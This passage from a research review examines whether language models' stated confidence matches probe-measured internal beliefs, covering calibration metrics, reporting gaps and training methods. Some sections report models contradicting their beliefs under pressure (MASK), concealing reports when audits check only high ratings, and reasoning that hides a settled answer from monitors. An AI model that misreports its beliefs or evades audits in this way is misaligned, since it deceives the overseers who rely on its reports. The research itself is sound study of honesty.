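| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | not reported | 0.398 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling did as well as the probe. It did much worse on the other factual questions, which were far harder. Suppose that answers given with "90%" confidence are right 80% of the time on easy trivia. A fixed correction will still change 90% to 80% on harder questions, even if such answers are right only 30% of the time there. The probe did better on the harder questions, so it was using information that the stated number didn't contain.

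On the math problems, however, the probe's ECE was almost nine times that of the uncorrected stated confidence. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence, but its probabilities were on the wrong scale. Stated confidence had the lower ECE mainly because the model was nearly always confident and nearly always right. A probe's scale therefore depends partly on the questions used to train it. We would not expect this if the probe simply measured the model's own degree of belief.

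Sarfati and colleagues did try rescaling in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' DCPO method, which rewards accurate confidence, and tested it on 145 competition math problems unlike the ones used to train the probe. After rescaling, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, the model's token probabilities. For Qwen3-8B without this training, the probe was better on both measures. The probe's ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for rescaled token probabilities, but that version of the model hadn't stated any confidence.

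In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with Qwen3.5-9B on tasks such as spotting deceptive messages and unsafe plans. After they rescaled the signals, confidence taken from the model's outputs generally had a lower ECE than probes did, but a linear probe had the best Brier score. Both can be true because the Brier score also measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

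### What the probe learns from outcomes

A probe trained on outcomes can be better calibrated than the belief it is supposed to measure, as the earlier example of a probe on a model like Ines showed. Sarfati and colleagues found a reason to take this possibility seriously when they looked for a good probe by training several types on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. One type, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, ranked answers well but was persistently overconfident. The covariance type ranked them about as well and was well calibrated.

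Both types of probe read the same activations, so at most one can give the model's degree of belief, and the researchers had no independent measure of belief with which to determine which one. They chose the covariance probe because it performed better. They compared the probes on the same 302 questions they used for the main figures, which may make the covariance probe look slightly better than it is.

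Another possibility is that a probe learns which questions are hard, which needn't involve the model's view of its own answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three models of similar size. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another's for the same question. On full sets of questions, the other models' activations generally worked about as well. The models agreed about 75–80% of the time on which questions they could answer, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the others too.

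Where the models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on math. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, as we'd expect if it came from the model retrieving its own memories.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two larger models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen made better predictions than Llama about both models' answers, so being the stronger model helped more than being the model that had given the answers.

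If a probe can predict a model's success equally well from another model's activations, successful prediction isn't evidence that the probe has found a private belief. But these findings don't show that probes miss a model's beliefs, because a human forecaster's confidence also depends on how hard a question looks, which other people can see too.

In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasts, much of the difficulty was visible in the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles contained the answer and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. Much of that performance could have come from detecting whether the articles pointed to a likely answer.

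Comparing a probe with a program that reads only the text helps to test this. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read a model's activations during its first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a program that counted words in the same text. A language model trained to read the text did better than the word counter, and across questions the probe didn't predict better than every such model. The activations still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question, which the difficulty of the question can't explain.

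In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe was weak at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. When Qwen3-14B gave both, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65% of the time. The figure was 64% for counting how often each answer appeared among ten attempts, and 60% for stated confidence. Most of the probe's apparent skill came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

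### Three confidence signals on the same questions

A reporting gap also depends on which stated number is compared with the probe. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested how much that number changes with the wording of the request. Five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters received factual and math questions and were asked for their confidence in three ways. They gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing earned nothing.

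The three measures barely agreed. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision. The models stated at least 90% in 87% of numerical answers, yet they passed on more than a quarter of those questions. Someone who believes an answer has probability *p* of being right expects to score *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, by giving it, so anyone at least 90% sure should answer. The same probe could therefore imply very different reporting gaps for one model, depending on how the researcher asked. These models are small, though, and Smolin and Wilder found much more agreement between formats in the strongest models.

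The researchers then compared three signals on 842 questions: stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. They calibrated the stated confidence first, and they had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would agree, not whether they would be right. The comparison uses a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

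Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. Resolution measures how far the success rates of high-confidence and low-confidence answers lie from the overall average, so a signal that sorts answers well has high resolution. (The calibration error here averages squared gaps, unlike the ECE.)

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
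| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. After calibration it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%, much like the earlier forecaster who says 70% every time. Judged by ECE alone, stated confidence would have looked best even though it was the least informative signal. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, by contrast, the probe had the lower ECE, although the stated probabilities ranked answers equally well.

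The same researchers also compared their probes with a program that used only the words of the question. In nine of 11 factual comparisons, the program did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe was useful. At its best layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the program's. But the researchers kept only the cases in which some layer beat the program, so those margins probably overstate the probe's advantage a little.

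### Changing the evidence behind a forecast

Researchers can also compare a probe with a stated probability by changing the evidence and checking whether both change. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, giving 1,303 comparisons. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of them. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt.

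Some of those 460 shifts may be noise, because each side of a comparison was an average of only three runs. If the standard deviation of the stated probability between identical runs is about 6.6 points, chance alone would produce as many shifts of more than five points as the researchers found. An article that had no effect on the forecast would also leave the reasoning unchanged.

Even if all the shifts are real, they show a gap between the model's explanation and its forecast, not between its belief and its stated probability. The stated probability changed when the article was missing, but the reasoning, which a reader might have relied on to see where the number came from, did not change.

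In a second experiment, the researchers added one misleading article, written by another language model, to the prompts for 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector because it registers influences that the reasoning leaves out. But the finding is closer to a sign that the stated probability is honest, since it tends to rise and fall with whatever the probe measures. The two could still differ by a constant amount.

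### Forecasting without reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecast comes from the written reasoning. They used a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, and made it skip its reasoning by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times normally.

The average stated confidence for a question was almost the same with or without reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from Al Jazeera news. The immediate answer matched the usual answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the answer after reasoning was correct 4% of the time and was the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

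Damani and colleagues observed that a model commits to an answer as it reasons, which inflates its token probabilities. But this forecaster's stated confidence was no lower when it skipped the reasoning, so the reasoning it writes for a particular question can't be the main source of any inflation in its stated confidence. The model may instead have learned to state high numbers in general, or it may have formed an overconfident belief while processing the prompt.

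Another sign of confidence was how concentrated the model's probability was among its eight most likely immediate answers. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the third where probability was most concentrated, and on 13% in the third where it was most spread out. Using this concentration to decide when to skip reasoning cut token use by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. A rule based on stated confidence helped less, because stated confidence tracked a question's difficulty rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

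Models also commit to answers early outside forecasting. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes could identify the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could identify it from the written reasoning, especially on easy questions. Between those two points, the text doesn't show which answer the model has settled on, but the answer it finally gives may still match its belief.

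### Model size, subject and unfamiliar questions

In at least one task, the advantage of probes shrinks as models grow. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests models on judging whether claims are supported. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a probe on it had an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's token probabilities for the two possible answers also ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.887.

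The small model's main problem was a misplaced threshold. A model that rates every claim as more likely than not to be supported will answer "supported" every time, even if it rates true claims higher than false ones. The 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly 94% of the time, and the probe separated true from false claims only slightly better than the token probabilities did (AUROC 0.989 versus 0.980).

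The probes' advantage in AUROC was about the same for the two GLM models (0.10 and 0.09 before the researchers removed the drafts) even though the models differ in size, so size doesn't explain the forecasting results. The probe had no such advantage for Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Training that model to forecast may have taught it to state what distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

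*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in 30 models, using token probabilities to measure internal confidence in its classification tasks. On individual questions the two were only weakly related, though more closely on easier questions and in stronger base models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to state higher confidence and had larger gaps between stated and internal confidence.

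In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasts, the probe had a smaller advantage on unfamiliar questions. It cut the ECE of Eternis-Forecaster 8B by about half on the main test set, but by only 28% on sports questions (from 0.089 to 0.064) and 21% on questions from Al Jazeera (from 0.178 to 0.140). The stated probabilities also ranked answers poorly on the Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC of 0.587, so rescaling would have made them calibrated but not very informative.

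Probes also do poorly on mistakes that a model makes consistently. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe gave that answer, on average, a 67% chance of being right. If those answers reflect what the model believes, a high stated probability for them is mostly an honest report of a mistaken belief, and comparing it with the probe won't reveal the mistake.

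## Is the gap a response to incentives or a failure to express?

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer, but a probe that fairly measures its belief gives 70%. The model may have learned to say 90% because graders rewarded high numbers, as Paul's clients do. Or it may have gained nothing by overstating, and the stated number may come from a part of its activations that has little to do with the 70%. Or the 90% may be an accident of wording, and the model would have said 75% if asked differently.

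| | Learned response to reward | Faulty route from signal to words | Noise from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model before any reward training | No gap of this kind | Gap | Gap |
| Direction of the gap | Toward what graders reward | Same for every audience | Varies with the wording |
| Average over many wordings | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| Retraining with a different reward | Gap follows the reward | Gap remains unless training repairs the route | No consistent change |

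Noise in stated probabilities can look like overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly believes that each of its answers has a 70% chance of being right, but states 60% or 80% at random. The answers given at 80% look overconfident because only 70% of them are right, but the answers given at 60% look underconfident by the same amount, so the average gap is zero. The stated probabilities of Eternis-Forecaster 8B don't fit this pattern, because those above 50% were too high while those below it were nearly calibrated.

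### Does the internal signal reach the words?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the gap is a failure to express. They studied small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, mostly versions from before post-training. They prompted the models to only answer a question, to only state how confident they were that they could answer it, or to do both.

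They trained one probe on activations from the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model got a question right in 50 attempts. They trained a second on activations from the confidence-only prompt to predict the confidence the model stated. On new questions, the first probe for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variation in success rates, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

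The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it when it writes the number.

Part of that separation could come from the prompts, since the probes used activations from different prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that putting a short question before a statement can rotate the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. But Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each quantity instead of one, and the two sets were 76 to 80 degrees apart on average, about as far as random sets (79 degrees).

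Directions at right angles can still carry related information, just as height and weight have separate axes on a graph even though taller people tend to be heavier. When Miao and Ungar took both directions from the confidence-only prompt, using differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine between them reached +0.26. So the stated number was somewhat related to accuracy.

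When the model had to give both an answer and a confidence, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, though the two extremes come from different layers. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of confidence. But their published prompt has the model give its confidence first, and they report using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem, so it is partly evidence that the wording of a request matters.

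They also changed the stated number directly by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. To find the direction, they asked each question with 11 instructions, some of which led the model to state high confidence and others low, and averaged the difference in activations between the high-confidence and low-confidence cases. On a set of math problems, adding this direction raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

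Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the stated number would match the probe's estimate. This cut the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. (They compared averages over 50 responses per question, so these figures aren't comparable with most other ECEs.)

The improvement shows that the probe is well calibrated and that researchers can control the stated number, but not that the model believed the probe's estimate all along. The same procedure would make Ines say 70% even though she believes 90%. The researchers also didn't test simply rescaling the stated numbers, which sometimes works as well as a probe.

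The stronger evidence against a pure incentive explanation is that these models stated poorly calibrated numbers before any reward training. Post-training may still have added to the problem. The post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen stated about 88% on average, higher than the originals did on any of the four datasets, while Mistral's average barely changed. Directions taken from the original models still steered the post-trained ones, so post-training seems to have raised the numbers without replacing the mechanism that produces them. Post-training includes both imitation and rewards, and we can't tell which raised the numbers.

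### A confidence formed before anyone asks

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found an approach that works better in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, then asked it to choose a confidence level such as "almost certain". A model's activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so what Gemma computes at the line break just after the answer can't depend on the later request for a confidence level.

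Steering the activations at that line break changed the stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer while it stated its confidence had no more effect than a control. The model apparently assesses its answer right after giving it, stores the assessment, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence.

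The stored assessment contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities may therefore be separate assessments of the same answer, so a difference between them is weak evidence of misreporting.

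The contrast with Miao and Ungar may come from timing. Their models rated their confidence before answering, when there was no answer to assess. The route from internal assessment to stated confidence could be faulty before an answer and sound after one. But the experiments on the stored assessment establish only that it influences the stated number, not that the two are on the same scale. The results would look the same if the model added ten points between the assessment stored at the line break and the number it states. Training could also have inflated the assessment itself, which would make the model more like Ines than Paul.

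*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence guides decisions. Four models answered hard factual multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. The researchers recorded each model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, which they rescaled to be calibrated. They then asked the same questions with an option to pass. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it passed on from 66.5% to 7.0%.

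Stated confidence helped predict which questions each of the four models would pass on, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. It did so despite being worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If the stated number were only for show, we wouldn't expect it to improve predictions of the model's decisions. Three of the models could write only a few tokens, so they couldn't write down an inflated number and then act on it, as models could have done in Smolin and Wilder's experiments.

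The researchers also looked for knowledge that neither confidence measure captured. A probe on Gemma's activations just before its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its token probabilities. After they controlled for both confidence measures, the information the probe still held about correctness predicted passing no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

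On these questions, there is little sign that the model held information about its errors that its stated probabilities left out. An overstated probability would mostly be an honest report of a poor belief. Miao and Ungar's probe looks more impressive partly because it predicted success rates across questions, and a probe can do well at that by detecting which questions are hard. The Gemma probe read only the position before the answer, but the stored assessment in the trivia experiments appeared after the answer.

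### How much depends on the wording?

Internal measures of a model's belief can be as unstable as its stated probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested this with five models and four sets of questions. It held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. The average token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Someone who took token confidence as the model's belief would therefore find a very different reporting gap in each case, even though the stated confidence was the same.

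The change also reversed which signal was better calibrated in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The difference in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its original size of 0.304. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 of stated confidence. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, not from where the answer began.

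Stated confidence also depended on wording. When researchers supplied a correct trivia answer, models stated 11 points more confidence if it was in the dataset's standard form than in another accepted form. They gave a correct answer only six points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. A reward for sounding sure wouldn't obviously favor one correct wording over another. The models themselves would have used the standard form much more often, so they may treat familiar wording as a sign of truth.

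"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for these effects, because the change in how token confidence ranked answers went in the same direction in all 20 combinations. Averaging over a few similar prompts might therefore not remove it. The change was also weaker in the models before post-training, so learning to follow instructions may have made their confidence depend more on which instructions they receive.

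### Statements under pressure

If a model makes whatever false statement a situation calls for, that is hard to explain by noise or by a fault in how the model expresses its beliefs. The MASK benchmark measures this behavior by comparing a model's neutral answers with what it says under pressure. To check that the model has a consistent belief, Ren and colleagues ask about each claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. They use another language model to interpret the responses, and its verdicts agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time.

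*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts set up a situation that encourages the model to misstate a well-known fact, or give it facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. The last kind tests whether the model sticks to a falsehood it has already told.

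The ten models in the original results table contradicted their beliefs in between 26.6% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2). Ren and colleagues found that instructing models to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and that changing their internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases.

Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. Small differences between companies' scores deserve little weight, though. xAI corrected the MASK results in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 within a week of the card's original date, according to the changelog.

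MASK is good evidence that models change their statements to suit the situation while answering neutral questions consistently. They may often be following instructions, since many of the prompts contain a request for the falsehood or something close to one. Rewards for following instructions could have produced this behavior, but such rewards differ from a reward for overstating confidence.

MASK also treats a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. If a model says 90% whenever it is asked how sure it is, whatever its activations indicate, a test built this way would record 90% as its belief. A model could therefore score high on honesty in MASK and still have a large gap between its stated probabilities and its beliefs in everyday use.

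### Do models work out what pays?

An experiment on explanations, not probabilities, helps to show what kind of incentive response to expect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had models answer questions and rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. A verifier can check a rating by replacing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. The score is a Brier score, so when the verifier checks a part with influence Δ, using *n* replacements, a rating of *r* brings an expected penalty of

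(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from chance variation in the check. If the influence is 0.5 and *n* is 3, the average penalty when the verifier checks a part is 0.083 for an honest rating and 0.333 for a rating of zero. Honesty is therefore best if the verifier chooses what to check at random. But if it mostly checks the parts that the model rates as important, a part rated zero escapes the check and gets no penalty, so honesty is no longer the best policy even under a proper scoring rule. A grader that checked only confident claims would create a similar incentive to understate probabilities.

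Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated agent that always chose the best-paying report. When the chance of a check rose with the rating, the agent gave 37% of the parts a rating of zero. When the checks were random, it reported truthfully on every part. Choosing 10% of the checks at random was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful.

They then had five Qwen and DeepSeek models choose from a list of possible reports. When the list included each report's expected reward, the models almost always chose the report with the highest one, switching between truthful and concealing reports as the checking rule changed. When the models had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under random checks, where it had the highest expected reward. In multi-round games with score feedback, the models' reports moved in the predicted direction,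 but less sharply.

The prompts told the models to maximize their reward. The first version also told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so success mainly required reading a table. The models did worse without the table, and those results are more informative. If models seldom work out an incentive from a description even when told to, they probably don't overstate their everyday confidence by calculating what each listener would reward. If rewards do cause the gap, it is more likely a habit from training, which needn't change from one listener to the next.

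### Tests that would separate the explanations

Some of the most informative natural experiments on human forecasters changed their incentives, as when analysts became anonymous. Researchers can make similar changes for a language model and also read its activations. The useful test keeps the evidence the same, changes something that should affect only the report, and tracks both the stated probability and an internal measure. Several experiments have done part of this.

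| What the test changes | Closest experiment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The audience's known view | Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions | Stated probabilities and an internal measure |
| How the audience will use the report | Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would score their probabilities | An actual reward and an internal measure |
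| The confidence required to act | Kumaran and colleagues told models to pass below a given confidence | Stated probabilities under each instruction |
| The training reward | Damani and colleagues trained one model with two different rewards | An internal measure before and after |

To test the effect of the reader's view, a researcher could tell the model that the reader expects 30% in one version of a prompt and 90% in another. If the model has learned to seek agreement, its stated probability should follow the reader's view while the internal measure does not change. If the gap comes from a faulty route between the model's internal estimate and its stated probability, the stated probability should not change either. If the gap is noise, any changes should be unrelated to the reader's view. As with human forecasters, the view must carry no information about the answer, so the prompt could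 explain that the reader picked a number at random.

The internal measure could also be misleading, because a probe may pick up an opinion stated in the prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues found. To avoid this, the prompt can give the reader's view after the question and the model's answer. The activations at the line break after the answer are then identical in both versions, so any change in the stated probability must arise later. A second probe reading just before the model states its number could help show whether the model revised its assessment or changed only the probability it reported.

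The abstention experiment shows why it matters where confidence is measured. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to pass whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The model's confidence, measured beforehand without a threshold, still predicted its decisions. But its token probabilities in the prompts with a threshold already reflected the instruction, so treating them as beliefs would have suggested that the threshold had changed what the model believed. GPT-4o also didn't follow the instruction literally. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to pass as to answer at a threshold of only 46%.

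Researchers could vary the visibility of a report by telling the model, for instance, that a reader will compare its number with other forecasters' numbers, or that only an automatic scoring program will see it. The closest existing result is mostly negative. Yamin and colleagues announced a squared-error score, and this had no clear effect on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. The models may have had no reporting gap that depended on the audience, or they may have had a fixed habit, or they may not have inferred what the announcement implied.

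Of these tests, only changing the training reward can show a habit forming. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same questions with confidence bonuses of different sizes, including zero. They would fit a probe before training and leave it unchanged, because a probe refitted to outcomes afterward would reflect the model's new success rates. They could then use the probe to check whether a bonus had raised only the stated probability or the belief as well.

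The fixed probe would have to remain valid as the network changed. Du and colleagues found that truth directions largely survive post-training, which makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Sarfati and colleagues came close to the full test when they trained Qwen3-8B to state accurate confidence and then used a probe on it. But the version without that training hadn't stated any confidence, so they couldn't measure how the gap changed.

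A successful experiment of this kind would show that a reward can create a gap, but not that rewards created the gap in a model people already use. To test that, researchers would need versions of the model saved before post-training, after the imitation stage and after the reward stage. If the gap first appeared in the last version, that would be evidence that rewards created it.

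## Can a model be trained to state what it internally represents?

To train a model to state its beliefs, researchers need a target number to compare with the one the model states. They have tried three targets, which correct different errors: the eventual outcome, the consistency of the model's answers when it is asked repeatedly, and a probe's estimate from the model's activations.

### Three targets

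Suppose a model believes that each event in a class has a 70% chance of happening but states 90%, and 60% of the events happen. Suppose also that the available evidence doesn't distinguish one event from another, so it supports 60% for each. The belief error is then 10 points and the reporting gap is 20, while comparing the stated probabilities with the outcomes gives an error of 30.

Training on outcomes with a proper scoring rule, as RLCR does, pushes the stated probability toward 60%. If the model still believes 70%, it will then understate its belief by 10 points. Training may also reduce only the belief error. For example, the model may learn to read the evidence better and come to believe 60%, but still add 20 points and state 80%. Its stated probability would be 10 points more accurate, but the reporting gap would still be 20 points.

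The second target is consistency, meaning how often the model gives the same answer. If the model predicts "yes" in 70 of 100 attempts, training teaches it to state 70%. This closes the gap between what the model states and what it believes, but doesn't correct errors in the belief itself. It works only if the model's answers vary in proportion to its belief. A model that believes 70% and always gives the more likely answer will predict "yes" in all 100 attempts, so training would teach it to state 100% and widen the gap.

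A probe that reads the model's belief also gives a target of 70%. A probe fitted to outcomes would read 60%, so training on its readings has the same effect as training on outcomes. The table assumes the belief stays at 70%.

| Target | Model learns to state | Reporting gap | Error visible in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +20 | +30 |
| Outcomes | 60% | −10 | 0 |
| Consistency, if answers vary with belief | 70% | 0 | +10 |
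| Consistency, if the model always gives the likelier answer | 100% | +30 | +40 |
| Probe that reads the belief | 70% | 0 | +10 |
| Probe fitted to outcomes | 60% | −10 | 0 |

Someone who wants a usable forecast should prefer 60%, while someone who wants to know what the model internally represents should prefer 70%. The difference in accuracy is small here, since stating 70% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.09 for stating 90%.

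Outcomes are the easiest training target to obtain. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score applied to the tokens that express confidence, and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) up to 54.7% better than the best alternative method. If a model nearly always outputs 95%, reinforcement learning has few other probabilities to reward, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first fine-tuning the model to state a better range of numbers.

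### Matching the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to state confidence that matches their own uncertainty. They call this match "faithful" calibration and distinguish it from "factual" calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. The models attach a confidence to each sentence of an answer. The researchers estimate a model's own confidence in the sentence from how consistent its sampled responses are. They mainly reward the model for stating a number close to that estimate, but also reward correct answers, factual calibration and the right format.

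The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will turn out to be faithful. For responses with above-average faithfulness, a more accurate prediction gives more weight to the faithfulness part of the training signal. If the model predicts 60% and the true share is 80%, that part is multiplied by 1.96, while a perfect prediction doubles it.

The models were trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including ones on math and science. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the extra weighting, Llama's score reached 0.77 and Qwen's fell slightly to 0.51.

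This training changed the models' answers as well as their stated probabilities, and so changed the consistency that stands for belief. A Brier score computed from consistency alone, without the stated numbers, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. The change helped here, but it shows that a model can close the gap by changing either its stated probability or its consistency. The model in the example could lower its stated probability to 70%, or it could answer "yes" more uniformly until its consistency reached 90%, which would make it like Ines instead of Paul.

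Improving one kind of calibration can also worsen the other. The Llama version without the extra weighting was less faithful but had a better Brier score (0.20).

### A planned test that failed

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried a simpler method on Gemma 3 4B, registering the method and the rules for judging it before collecting any evaluation data. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805.

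For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by the target. The registered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95%. The model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from, and it still stated high confidence nearly every time. Under the registered rules, this result meant the project should stop.

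Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions.

| Version | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Registered plan | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
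| Shuffled targets | 0.501 | not reported | not reported |

The model now separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones, and the control shows that practicing the format alone wouldn't have taught it this. But it almost always gave 5% or 95%, because about 85% of the training questions had one of those two targets. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, so both probabilities were still off by about 17 or 18 points.

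Accuracy fell by nearly eight points in both versions, so the wrong answers in the unfiltered training set probably weren't the main cause. Training therefore changed the answers as well as the confidence, and the new answers may have been easier to sort. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The rise is hard to interpret because the training also changed the format of the answers, and only 66 of the control model's 498 responses could be scored. Cacioli calls the unfiltered result exploratory because it came from one model and one training run, after the planned test had failed.

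Cacioli set the targets by counting correct answers, so the method is less about self-consistency than its name suggests. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. Counting correct answers requires an answer key, which makes the target closer to an outcome than to a belief. It also helps explain why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, since the number of correct answers to a question is an excellent predictor of whether one more answer will be correct. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to flag many of the questions it gets wrong, but not that the model already believed those answers were wrong and said otherwise.

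### Learning from a probe

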